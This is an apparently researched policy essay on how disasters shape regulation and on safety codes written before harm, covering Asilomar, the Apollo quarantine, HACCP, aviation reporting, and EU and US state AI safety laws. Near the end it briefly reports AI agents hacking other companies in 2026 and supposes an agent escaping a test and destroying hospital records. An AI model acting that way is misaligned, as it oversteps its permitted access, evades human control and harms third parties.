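The number of deaths poorly predicted the size of the government's response. Bhopal killed more than 2,000 people, and the main American result was a public register of toxic emissions, which in 2004 cost $6.6 million out of the Environmental Protection Agency's budget of $8.4 billion. Nobody died at Three Mile Island, but the government tightened its supervision of nuclear plants, partly by expanding a resident inspector program it had authorised two years before the accident. Love Canal led to Superfund, a toxic waste cleanup program that had cost about $30 billion by 2000. Kahn attributes the program's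 size to the large number of abandoned sites, which had no owners the government could push to clean them up.

### Harms that produced no rule

Histories of regulation usually start with a rule and look back for the disaster behind it. Suppose an industry has 100 serious accidents in a century, and 10 of them each lead to a new rule. Regulators also write 2 rules that no accident prompted. Disasters then led to 10 of the 12 rules, or 83 percent, and a historian who studies only the rules may conclude that disasters cause rules. But only 10 percent of the accidents led to a rule, and that is the percentage we need to estimate how likely the next accident is to produce one.

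Looking backwards from a law also makes coincidences look like causes. If serious accidents happen at random, once every five years on average, the chance that at least one falls in the three years before any given date is 1 − e<sup>−3/5</sup>, or about 45 percent. Nearly half of all laws would then pass within three years after a serious accident, even if accidents had no influence on Congress.

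*Policy Shock* (2017), a collection of studies of oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises in the United States, Europe and Japan, does not solve this problem. Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) explain in its closing chapter, *Recalibrating risk*, that they chose cases in which some change typically followed a crisis because they wanted to know how regulation changes, not whether it does. The responses in their cases range from cosmetic measures that mask inaction to much tighter standards. Balleisen and colleagues suggest that mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy may be examples of crises without significant regulatory change.

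Factory dust is a closer parallel to drug manufacturing because the missing rule was a process code. Fine particles of sugar, flour, wood or metal can explode when they hang in the air near a spark, and the main precaution is to stop them from building up. In 2006 the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, counted 281 dust fires and explosions over 25 years that killed 119 people. It recommended that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issue a dust standard based on the National Fire Protection Association's voluntary codes. In February 2008 a sugar refinery in Port Wentworth, Georgia, exploded and killed 14 workers.

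The House passed a bill that April to force OSHA to act, but the Senate did not. OSHA started work on a dust rule in 2009 and dropped it from its agenda in 2017. Its inspectors could still enforce general duties, such as the duty to keep a workplace free of recognised hazards, but in a dispute they had to argue over what those duties required employers to do about dust. FDA had been in a similar position with Abbott's glass bottles in 1969.

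The dust case had identifiable victims, a cause that engineers understood, a text to copy and an agency with the power to issue a rule. Two things may explain why no rule followed. Dust is a hazard in bakeries, sawmills, metal shops and many other businesses, so no single industry had its reputation at stake. OSHA is also slow. The Government Accountability Office found in 2012 that the agency's standards had taken more than seven years on average, much longer than the public pays attention to an explosion.

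### The conditions that recur

*Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (Balleisen 2014), a conference presentation on the work behind the book, lists factors that separate significant change from cosmetic change, including earlier reforms that had stalled, the severity of the harm, clear villains and victims, and a series of similar events. Comparing these factors with the drug cases suggests five conditions.

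For a disaster to produce a rule, the public has to be able to see the victims. The deaths of children who had taken medicine for a sore throat made a stronger case for a new law than the deaths of pneumonia patients who didn't wake up. The victims can be far away, but the public has to believe that the same thing could happen at home. According to Balleisen, this depends partly on whether the technology at home is similar. Union Carbide, which owned the Bhopal plant, made the same chemical in West Virginia, whereas American nuclear regulators could respond to questions about Chernobyl by pointing out that their reactors had a different design.

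Investigators also have to be able to trace the harm to a cause. Without lot numbers and a laboratory that could identify phenobarbital, the Winthrop deaths might never have become public. Nobody ever identified most of the victims of Abbott's contaminated fluids.

A prepared draft matters because attention fades faster than people can write good rules. The oil spill bill had been pending since 1975, the food and drug bill since 1933, and the 1962 manufacturing clause since 1960. A working practice can also serve as the draft, as with the tamper-resistant packaging that manufacturers knew how to make before the Tylenol deaths.

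Changes came fastest where an agency already had some authority, as with the Cutter vaccine and Tylenol. An agency that can act alone may also reduce the pressure for a broader law, as FDA perhaps did in 1941 with its questions for new drug applicants.

The evidence is weakest for the last condition, that some firms expect to gain when every competitor has to meet the same minimum. Cavers thought the better companies of the 1930s would have gained from stricter rules, but not by enough to overcome their fear of new burdens. But as Copeland softened the advertising provisions, more and more leading advertisers concluded that only FDA could control the industry's "black sheep". So some firms may support a common minimum once they know what it will cost them.

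| Condition | Elixir, 1937 | Winthrop tablets, 1941 | Thalidomide, 1962 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible victims | Yes, many of them children | Few, since illness masked the deaths | Yes, though mostly abroad |
| Traceable cause | Yes, one solvent | Yes, one contaminated batch | Yes, one drug |
| Prepared draft | Yes for the Act, no for safety review | No bill, but "adequate" was already law | Yes, from 1960 |
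| Agency with authority | Very little | Yes, over new drugs | Yes over new drugs, little over old ones |
| Firms that gain | A few, late | No clear evidence | Yes, some large firms |
| Result | New law in eight months | New questions for applicants | New law within a year |

Winthrop's was the only one of these three disasters that better manufacturing would have prevented, and it had the smallest effect on the statute.

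The table does not test the conditions independently, because they come partly from the same three cases. The dust explosions are a somewhat fairer test, and they led to no rule even though four of the five conditions were met. The conditions make a rule more likely, but a slow agency or effective opposition can still stop it.

### Whether crisis laws are any good

The sharpest argument about the quality of such laws concerns the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in the summer of 2002 after accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. The vote was 423 to 3 in the House and 99 to 0 in the Senate. The Act barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting services to the companies they audited, and required company boards to have fully independent audit committees.

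Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, attacked the Act in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005). She reviewed the existing research on several of its main requirements and found that most of it gave little reason to expect them to work. Members of Congress had paid almost no attention to that research. They were in a hurry, an election was near, and nobody wanted to defend corporate fraud. Reformers had promoted many of the Act's ideas for years, and the scandals gave them their chance. Having a draft ready helps a law pass, but the law can still be a bad one.

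In *Regulating in the Dark* (2012) Romano extended the argument to financial crises generally. Legislators write the law before anyone understands what caused the crisis, markets then change, and the American political system makes a bad statute very hard to repeal. She proposes that crisis laws carry a sunset clause, so that they lapse after a few years unless Congress reviews and renews them, and that regulators have more freedom to grant exemptions in the meantime.

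John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, replied in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012). His argument rests on the economist Mancur Olson's work on why some groups organise and others do not. A bank hires lobbyists because it may gain or lose millions from one paragraph of a rule, while millions of investors may each lose only a few dollars, so hardly any write a letter. The banks win in normal times. A crash briefly makes investors angry enough for a politician to organise them, and Coffee thinks serious reform is possible only then. Afterwards the public loses interest, and enforcement weakens while the lobbyists carry on. A sunset clause would schedule the next vote for a time when only the industry was paying attention. If Coffee is right, Congress is choosing between a hasty law and no law, because the calm and well-informed reform that Romano would prefer rarely happens.

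Drug history supports Coffee's account of how laws get passed. Opponents held up the food and drug bill for more than four years before the elixir deaths. The 2007 draft on compounding pharmacies also stalled, and Congress acted only after the meningitis outbreak. Kahn's figures on hearings and campaign money also support this account.

Romano's criticism applies better to the detailed rules. FDA's hurried first Tylenol rule, for instance, needed strengthening after more people died. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review article about a vetoed Californian AI bill, uses the American steamboat laws of 1838, 1852 and 1871 as examples of regulation that failed to prevent harm. The 1838 law required boiler inspections but gave inspectors no technical standard, and boilers kept exploding. Congress added pressure tests and a proper inspection service in 1852. The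 article concludes that early rules for a new technology succeed only with technical expertise, central oversight and a way to adapt.

A hasty law does less damage if the urgent part is short and the details can change. The 1962 clause stated the duty to follow good manufacturing practice in one sentence and left the details to FDA, which could revise them later. Congress therefore did not have to work out technical requirements in the middle of a scandal. Balleisen also raises the possibility of a permanent, independent body to investigate crises, as the National Transportation Safety Board does for plane crashes in the United States. Such a body could establish causes while the public still cares.

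Reviewing the details regularly is safer than letting the duty itself expire. If the 1962 clause had been set to expire after five years, Congress would have had to renew it in 1967, when thalidomide was no longer in the news. Firms struggling to comply would have had strong reason to lobby against renewal, and FDA could not yet have shown that the clause would hold up in court.

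## Safety codes written before a major harm

People who write a safety code before anyone has been hurt have to guess what the danger will be. Genetic engineers and the Apollo program both wrote rules for harms that never occurred. Food companies already had a code when deaths led the government to require it. American aviation got its first safety law at the industry's request, but it took a crash to produce a national system for reporting near misses.

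### Genetic engineering

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to join DNA from the monkey virus SV40 to bacterial DNA and put the hybrid into *Escherichia coli* (E. coli), a bacterium that lives in the human gut. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters. A colleague telephoned to object, and Berg postponed that part of the work, according to Donald Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder of American medical research, for most of the controversy that followed.

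Scientists soon learned to use an enzyme that cuts DNA so that pieces from different species can stick together. In July 1974 a committee under Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in a cell. The pause was voluntary, and scientists in other countries also observed it.

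About 150 molecular biologists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume the recombinant DNA experiments they had stopped. They had little evidence about the risk, because nobody had been hurt and the stopped experiments included those that could have measured it. Two British bacteriologists presented data suggesting that K-12, the usual laboratory strain of E. coli, was unlikely to pass new genes to other gut bacteria. Fredrickson writes that the debate moved too fast for the participants to reflect properly on such findings.

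Some participants wanted fewer restrictions, including James Watson, who had signed the call for a pause but now wanted to end it without the detailed rules that one working group proposed. Science for the People, an activist group, wanted the pause to continue until the public had a say. On the last morning, the participants approved a provisional statement that most experiments should resume under safeguards and the most dangerous ones should still be deferred. Only four or five people raised their hands against it. NIH's new advisory committee quickly adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

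The scientists also wanted to protect their independence. The evening before, lawyers had told them about negligence suits, and one had suggested that the Secretary of Labor might end up with authority over their work. One of the organisers later said the recommendations were partly a defensive move to keep the issue away from the public and Congress (Hadshar, 2023, *Standards in biosafety & biosecurity*).

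NIH issued its full Guidelines in June 1976. They sorted experiments by their supposed danger and assigned each type a level of physical containment.

| Level | What the laboratory needed |
|---|---|
| P1 | Ordinary open benches and standard good practice |
| P2 | Restricted access, and safety cabinets for steps that produce a lot of spray |
| P3 | Air that flows inwards, and safety cabinets for all open work |
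| P4 | An isolated area with airlocks, sealed cabinets, and showers for staff on the way out |

A second scale covered biological containment, which meant using organisms that could not survive outside the laboratory. EK1 was the ordinary K-12 strain. At EK2, no more than one bacterium in 100 million was supposed to survive in the wild, and EK3 required further tests to confirm this. A researcher could sometimes use a less secure laboratory by choosing a strain less able to survive outside it. The Guidelines also banned some experiments.

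### How the NIH Guidelines became binding, and on whom

The Guidelines were not regulations, so breaking them was not in itself illegal. But NIH and the National Science Foundation paid for most of the research, and a scientist who ignored the Guidelines could lose this funding. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without authorisation. NIH found that Cline had broken the Guidelines and the federal rules that protect human subjects. The ethicist LeRoy Walters writes in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir of the controversy that NIH penalised Cline's existing grants and limited new ones for three years.

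NIH could do this without a new law because its director already had the authority to set conditions for the research it funded, but it had no such authority over private companies. A committee of federal agencies concluded in 1977 that only a statute could extend the Guidelines to all American laboratories. Members of Congress introduced 12 bills to regulate the research in 1977 and 1978, but none became law. Fredrickson, in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, writes that scientists lobbied hard against the bills and that Congress gradually lost interest. In 1977, Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed an ordinance that made the Guidelines compulsory for every laboratory in the city, including private ones, although nobody had been hurt.

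Companies elsewhere seem to have followed the Guidelines anyway. Berg thought they were stricter about it than universities, because they could afford secure buildings and feared that angry neighbours would shut them down. Hadshar is only 60 percent confident in the broader claim that voluntary compliance can exceed compulsory compliance, and the evidence for it here is largely the impression of one organiser, Berg. Hadshar is somewhat more confident that the voluntary Guidelines helped to prevent a binding law.

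### Thirty months without a revision

The Guidelines needed changes within six months. Fredrickson admits that the drafters had consulted too few infectious disease experts, who could have explained how unlikely K-12 was to cause an epidemic. The rules for viral DNA also needed more thought.

NIH had promised to revise the Guidelines often, but it had no written procedure for doing so, and its staff had no power to make even small changes. The advisory committee began a new draft in January 1977. NIH held a two-day hearing in December, published a proposal the following July, and then held another hearing and reviewed 170 letters. Environmental groups demanded more procedure, and officials in NIH's parent department checked the legal basis of each step. The new version took effect on January 2, 1979, thirty months after the first.

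The British had written a shorter set of minimum rules and let a central committee develop them case by case. The Americans had tried to put much more in the rules themselves, so more of it could become outdated.

The 1979 version of the Guidelines exempted many experiments and lowered the containment level for others. It also included a procedure for changing the rules further or abolishing them. By about 1982, local institutions handled most of the remaining oversight. Walters estimates that Asilomar and the Guidelines delayed the research by two or three years at most.

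### The Apollo quarantine

NASA had faced a similar problem in the 1960s, because astronauts returning from the Moon might bring any lunar microbes back to Earth. Few scientists expected to find life there, but a 1964 conference convened by the National Academy of Sciences recommended a quarantine because an unknown organism might do enormous harm to people or crops. The Public Health Service and the Department of Agriculture then joined NASA on a committee to plan it.

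The Apollo 11 astronauts were to stay in isolation until 21 days after their exposure to the Moon, while technicians in a special laboratory in Houston exposed mice, quail, insects, fish and plants to lunar dust. On July 16, 1969, the day of the launch, NASA adopted a regulation that let it quarantine anyone who had been exposed and made breaking the quarantine a crime.

The quarantine was weakest at landing. Planners had wanted to keep the crew sealed in the capsule until it was aboard the recovery ship, but NASA judged it too dangerous to lift the capsule with the astronauts inside. So swimmers opened the hatch in the Pacific and passed in isolation suits. The vents that let in fresh air for the crew also let cabin air escape, so any lunar microbes in the cabin could have reached the ocean before the crew reached the quarantine facility. In Houston, gloves on the sealed cabinets leaked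 or tore, and some technicians had to go into quarantine.

The committee knew about the problem with the capsule's landing and accepted it. NASA could have fixed it only by redesigning the capsule or its recovery, which might have delayed the Moon landing beyond Kennedy's deadline of 1970. The astronauts' immediate safety and the schedule therefore took priority over guarding against a danger that most people involved thought was imaginary.

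NASA dropped the quarantine after Apollo 14, the third landing, because the samples were dry, had very little carbon and showed no sign of life. It removed the regulation in 1991. The animals stayed healthy, but this did not show that the containment worked, because there were no dangerous microbes to contain. The same procedures might have failed if there had been.

### Food for astronauts, then for everyone

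Hazard analysis and critical control point (HACCP) is a process code for food. A company lists what could go wrong at each step of production, such as bacteria surviving cooking. It then picks the steps where it can prevent or remove a hazard, monitors those steps continually and keeps records.

The food company Pillsbury developed HACCP with NASA and the US Army around 1960, because an astronaut with food poisoning could endanger a mission. The team first tried to rely on testing the finished food, but *Happy 50th Birthday to HACCP* (Stier and Sperber, 2009) reports that they had to test so much of it that little was left to eat. NASA already required its engineers to look for every point at which a spacecraft could fail, and the team applied this method to food. Pillsbury began using HACCP for its ordinary products after glass turned up in farina, a cereal that many parents fed to babies.

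Pillsbury presented HACCP at a national conference in 1971, but it had little immediate effect. That summer, canned soup from Bon Vivant caused a fatal outbreak of botulism, a paralysing food poisoning. Investigators found botulinum toxin in 5 of 324 cans, according to Food Safety Magazine. A random test of 20 cans would probably have missed them all. In August, Campbell recalled chicken vegetable soup after finding the toxin in it. FDA knew of no illnesses from it, so this was a near miss.

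The canning companies' trade association, the National Canners Association, asked FDA for regulation and sent it a proposal, which FDA published for comment as a draft rule. Pillsbury trained FDA's inspectors in September 1972, with 11 days of classes and 10 days in canning plants. The final manufacturing rules came out in January 1973. According to FDA's *Guide to Inspections of Low Acid Canned Food 4*, they were the first regulations to use parts of HACCP. FDA relied on an existing law that allowed it to require permits for foods whose contamination it could not detect after shipment. Canners that followed the rules did not need a permit, which gave them a strong reason to comply. FDA revised the rules in 1979.

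In 1919 and 1920, botulism from canned California olives killed 18 people in Ohio, Michigan and New York. According to Smithsonian Magazine, trade associations rushed to respond because they feared that customers would stop trusting canned food. HACCP existed before the 1971 deaths, but canners had known for decades about the danger it controlled.

Meat took longer. In 1985 a National Academy of Sciences report recommended that federal inspectors check a plant's HACCP records instead of making brief visits, but inspectors continued to rely mainly on sight, smell and touch, which cannot detect bacteria. In 1993 undercooked hamburgers from the Jack in the Box restaurant chain caused an outbreak of a dangerous strain of E. coli. *The Promise and Problems of HACCP* (2015), a report by the consumer group CFA, counts 623 people ill and four children dead, while the Food Safety and Inspection Service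 (FSIS), the agency that inspects meat, now puts illnesses at over 700.

According to NASA's *How the Moon Landing Led to Safer Food for Everyone*, the meat and poultry industries lobbied for regulation after the outbreak to win back customers. But many companies objected that FSIS was simply adding HACCP on top of the old inspection rules. Consumer groups worried that government inspectors would stop examining each carcass, and about 2,000 commenters insisted that HACCP should not replace this work. FSIS kept the carcass inspections, which the law required, and promised to review the old rules.

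The final rule, the Food Safety and Inspection Service's *Pathogen Reduction; Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP) Systems* (1996), applied to plants with at least 500 employees from January 1998, to smaller ones from 1999, and to the smallest from 2000. A plant needs a HACCP system to receive federal inspection, and without inspection it cannot legally sell its meat across state lines. Even with a code more than thirty years old, the government took three years after the outbreak to write a binding rule and almost four more to apply it to every plant.

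HACCP also changed as companies used it. The original three principles became seven, and the additions included fixed limits for each control point and a duty to correct the process when it goes outside them. In 2011, Congress extended a similar system to most other food. Stier and Sperber warn that HACCP suits some foods better than others. Pasteurising milk kills bacteria, but raw meat has no equivalent step, so even a careful meat plant can only reduce contamination.

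### Aviation

In the early years of American aviation, the federal government did not license civilian pilots or planes. *The First Federal Regulator for Aviation*, by the Federal Aviation Administration, describes the result as a widespread fear of chaos in the skies. Aviation businesses asked the government for safety standards because they believed flying could not reach its commercial potential without them. Like careful drug makers, careful airlines stood to lose customers when a reckless competitor had a disaster.

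President Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act on May 20, 1926. According to the FAA's history of its origins, the Act required the Secretary of Commerce to license pilots, certify that aircraft were fit to fly, and investigate accidents. The aviation industry had wanted the Act, which was binding because it set civil penalties for violations.

Small crashes had been killing pilots and passengers for years before the Act. The Navy airship *Shenandoah* also broke up in a storm in September 1925, killing 14 men, and Coolidge appointed a board under the banker Dwight Morrow to study aviation policy. But no airline disaster forced Congress to act, and airlines still carried few passengers. Downs, in *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926*, gives much of the credit for the law to Coolidge's political skill.

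The aviation industry's early support had produced a regulator but not every rule it would need, and later crashes changed the rules. A crash that killed Senator Bronson Cutting in 1935 added to the pressure for the new aviation law that Congress passed in 1938. After two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, killing 128 people, Congress created a new federal aviation agency with more control over air traffic.

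### Learning from near misses

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its way to Dulles airport, killing all 92 people aboard. An air traffic controller had cleared the plane for its approach, and the crew took this as permission to descend to an altitude that was safe only closer to the airport. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but no national system existed to pass the warning to TWA.

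The FAA started a reporting program in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports. NASA removes the names before it shares the reports' contents. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, although the FAA may still record the violation. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

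Pilots and controllers send these reports voluntarily. The FAA's own regulation bars it from using them for enforcement, with some exceptions, which gives people a reason to report a mistake that nobody else noticed.

The reports can expose a dangerous procedure before it kills anyone, but are less useful for measuring how common a problem is. If reports of confusing instructions double in a year, there may be twice as many confusing instructions, or pilots may have become more willing to report them.

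### Whether early rules do more harm than good

Critics of early rules argue that the people writing them do not yet understand the danger and will entrench the wrong practice. The NIH Guidelines support this argument, because they required costly containment for experiments that turned out to be harmless, and they were hard to change. Fredrickson adds in his memoir that the restrictions made it harder to find out what the real risks were.

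Detailed rules can also stay in force after better methods arrive. American meat regulations once specified how plants had to treat pork to kill trichinae, which are parasitic worms. *Elimination of Trichinae Control Regulations and Consolidation of Thermally Processed Commercially* (2018), a Federal Register notice, explains that these instructions were inconsistent with HACCP, under which each plant chooses and justifies its own controls. The notice came 22 years after FSIS adopted HACCP for meat.

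The usual reply is that a government can loosen a strict rule as evidence arrives. NIH did this, and NASA mostly did too. Scientists had a strong interest in relaxing the NIH Guidelines, and they were well organised. When a rule is too weak, there may be no comparable group pushing to strengthen it until someone is hurt, as John Coffee argued about financial regulation. So an early rule that is too strict may be easier to correct than one that is too lax, but only if someone has the power to change it and a procedure for doing so. Walters thinks the lack of such a procedure may have been a bigger problem than the strictness of the first version.

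Regulators can also gather evidence while a restriction is in force. NIH scientists put DNA from a mouse virus into E. coli under the strictest containment and gave the bacteria to mice to see whether the mice would become infected. Opponents sued to stop the study, but in 1978 a court refused to block it. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus, which supported lower containment levels.

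The objection that nobody can show that an early rule succeeded is harder to answer. If no harm follows, the rule may have prevented it or there may never have been any danger, and counting the years without a disaster does not settle which. Suppose each Moon landing had a probability *q* of bringing back something harmful, and that any harm would have been obvious. The chance of three harmless landings in a row is (1 − *q*)<sup>3</sup>, which stays above 5 percent until *q* reaches about 0.63. Three harmless landings therefore could not rule out even a danger that strikes more than half the time, and they were much weaker evidence than the chemistry of the rocks.

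By the same calculation, ten thousand harmless experiments would put the risk at no more than about 3 in 10,000 per experiment, but only for experiments of the same kind. They would provide little evidence about the experiments that the Guidelines had banned.

Fredrickson argues that we should judge Asilomar by what its participants knew in 1975 and ignore the later absence of harm. This standard is fair to the participants, but it could excuse almost any precaution against an unknown danger. Whether a precaution was reasonable also depends on the harm it caused. A delay of two or three years was a modest harm if there was a real chance of an epidemic, but it still hurt patients who needed the medicines that came from the research.

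HACCP was easier to evaluate because food poisoning is common, but the evidence is still mixed. According to GAO, FSIS estimated that its 1996 HACCP rule would cost industry and government $1.0 billion to $1.2 billion over 20 years and bring benefits of $7.1 billion to $26.6 billion. FSIS calculated those benefits by assuming that the rule would eliminate four kinds of bacteria from meat, which it could not do. An FDA adviser told NASA that the results are hard to quantify because health officials got better at detecting outbreaks while companies got better at preventing them.

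Canned food has a clearer record. IFT's *Keeping Botulism Out of Canned Foods*, written about 35 years after the soup cases, credits the 1973 rules with more than 25 years without a reported outbreak. An outbreak from canned chili sauce ended that period in 2007. Better equipment may explain some of the improvement, but the rules required canners to control the known cause of botulism in canned food.

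Laboratories have much weaker data. One expert told Hadshar that biosafety had almost no evidence to work from because nobody collected figures such as the number of incidents per laboratory per year. The expert wanted laboratories to report incidents so that regulators could see whether a new rule had made any difference.

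## What AI safety codes require and how they compare with GMP

As of December 2026, two binding process codes for advanced AI are in force: the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53. Laws in New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027, though the main duties in the Illinois law begin a year later. Legislators passed all four laws before the middle of 2026, when AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked other companies. All four rely heavily on safety rules that each developer writes for itself.

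### Company safety frameworks

Those rules began as voluntary safety frameworks. In a framework, the developer names a dangerous capability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, chooses tests for it and sets a threshold. If a model's results cross the threshold, the developer has promised to take certain precautions, such as blocking some answers or guarding the model more closely against theft.

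*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory helped write in 2025. Its "yellow lines" call for more protection and oversight, and its "red lines" can stop a model's development or release. One red line is making harmful biological agents easier to obtain, and the framework uses standard sets of biology questions to measure how close a model is to crossing it.

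Anthropic published the first company framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks. That December, 17 Chinese companies signed separate commitments, which included safety assessments before release. A company that broke these promises risked embarrassment but not a fine, as did a firm that ignored its trade association's code.

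### The European Union's Act and Code

The AI Act became law in 2024. It puts extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The company must test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

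These duties are broad, like the word "adequate" in the 1938 drug law. A Code of Practice from July 2025 gives the details. Signing it is voluntary, but the duties apply whether or not a company signs. According to Zhang and colleagues, a company that follows the Code can use it to show that it complies with the Act, while other companies have to show this another way.

The Code covers four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of human control over an AI system; sophisticated cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. A company that signs it agrees to write a framework before it puts a model on the market. In the framework, the company sorts capabilities into tiers, including at least one that current models have not reached, and estimates when its future models might reach it. The company also sets points during a model's life that trigger lighter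 tests, such as a certain amount of training or number of users.

Under the Code, a company has two days to report an incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. A report is not an admission of wrongdoing. NASA's reporting scheme for pilots goes further, since it usually protects them from a fine or suspension.

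The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, and require a company to restrict or withdraw one. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that fines can reach 3 percent of yearly sales and that the first investigations could open as early as December. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers already disagree about how far the Act reaches.

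### Three American state laws

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The law (reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI laws, as *California SB 53*, 2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the European threshold. Most of its duties apply to "large" developers, which had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

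A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework that covers ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, precautions, cybersecurity and use of outside evaluators. When it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models inside the company.

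The law covers only catastrophic risks. It defines these as foreseeable risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

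New York's governor signed a first version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and the final version on March 27, 2026, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California in regulating development of frontier AI models* (2026). The Act closely follows California's law, but it requires a company to describe its practices "in detail" in its framework. It also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services and lets the department issue regulations, as FDA has done under the 1962 drug law.

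The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars a large developer from operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a statement of its owners and contacts and paid its share of the office's costs. This is registration rather than approval, because the office does not decide whether the model is safe.

The Illinois legislature passed its AI safety law on May 29, 2026, and the governor signed it in early July. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate during the bill's passage. Illinois is the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

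| | EU Act and Code | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold, in operations | 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>26</sup> | 10<sup>26</sup> | 10<sup>26</sup> |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | None | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Deadline for incident reports | From 2 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of yearly sales | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
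| Start | Duties 2025, enforcement August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 |

In all three states the deadline falls to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours start when the developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so it cannot gain time with a long internal inquiry.

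The fines differ far more than the deadlines. For a company with $20 billion in yearly sales, a 3 percent fine is $600 million, while California's maximum for one violation is $1 million, which the company takes in about every 26 minutes. Only the state's attorney general can sue for that fine. Bad publicity may worry a large company more than California's fine does.

The state laws could still affect developers nationwide. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard because developers will offer their best models in all three states. Congress has not passed a comparable law, though bills are pending. A December 2025 executive order called for action against state AI laws, including possible lawsuits, but Zhang and colleagues note that overriding these laws would generally take an act of Congress.

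### How voluntary practices gain force through negligence law

Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary AI standards already carry some legal force in the United States because courts can use them to judge negligence. They cite a 1932 case in which a tugboat owner had to pay for not carrying radios, even though few other owners carried them.

If an AI agent escaped from a test and destroyed a hospital's records, the hospital could sue the developer. It would have to prove that the developer owed it a duty of care, did not take reasonable care, and thereby caused the damage. To show what reasonable care required, its lawyers could cite the developer's own framework, other developers' frameworks, or the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. If four of five leading developers tested whether an agent could escape before letting it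 run unattended, the fifth would have trouble explaining why it did not. Even if none of them did, the hospital might win, because common practice does not determine what is reasonable.

Judge Hand, who decided the tugboat case, later gave a rough formula for reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is negligent if it left out a precaution whose cost *B* is less than the probability of the harm *P* times the size of the loss *L*, or *B* < *PL*. If a $2 million safety test would lower the chance of a $1 billion loss by one percentage point, it would prevent an expected loss of $10 million, so a careful company would run it. If the test would lower the chance by only a tenth of a point, it would prevent an expected loss of $1 million and wouldn't be worth its cost. With a new AI risk, nobody may know which figure is closer to the truth, and a court would have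 to rely on experts who disagree.

The new state laws leave negligence claims in place. SB 53 does not relieve developers of duties under other laws or limit existing remedies. New York's Act gives private citizens no right to sue over violations of the Act itself, but people who are harmed can still sue for negligence. In early 2025, the EU abandoned a proposed AI Liability Directive that would have defined the duty of care for such lawsuits.

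Negligence law is weak when victims cannot trace their harm to a particular product, and this problem applies to AI as it did to drugs. Most of the patients who sued over Abbott's contaminated fluids lost because they could not prove which lot they had received. Similarly, the victim of a cyberattack may never learn which AI model the attacker used. Lawsuits may also discourage developers from making precise promises, since a vague framework gives plaintiffs less to cite against them.

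### The AI codes and GMP, part by part

The table below compares the AI laws with the main parts of GMP. The European column includes the Code for companies that rely on it, and the state columns include duties that have not yet taken effect.

| Part of GMP | EU | California and New York | Illinois | Main gap compared with GMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written procedures | Required | Required | Required | The states set no minimum quality |
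| Records | Partly required | Partly required | Partly required | No full file for each version of a model |
| Independent quality unit | Partly required | Partly required | Partly required | No independent unit with power to block a release |
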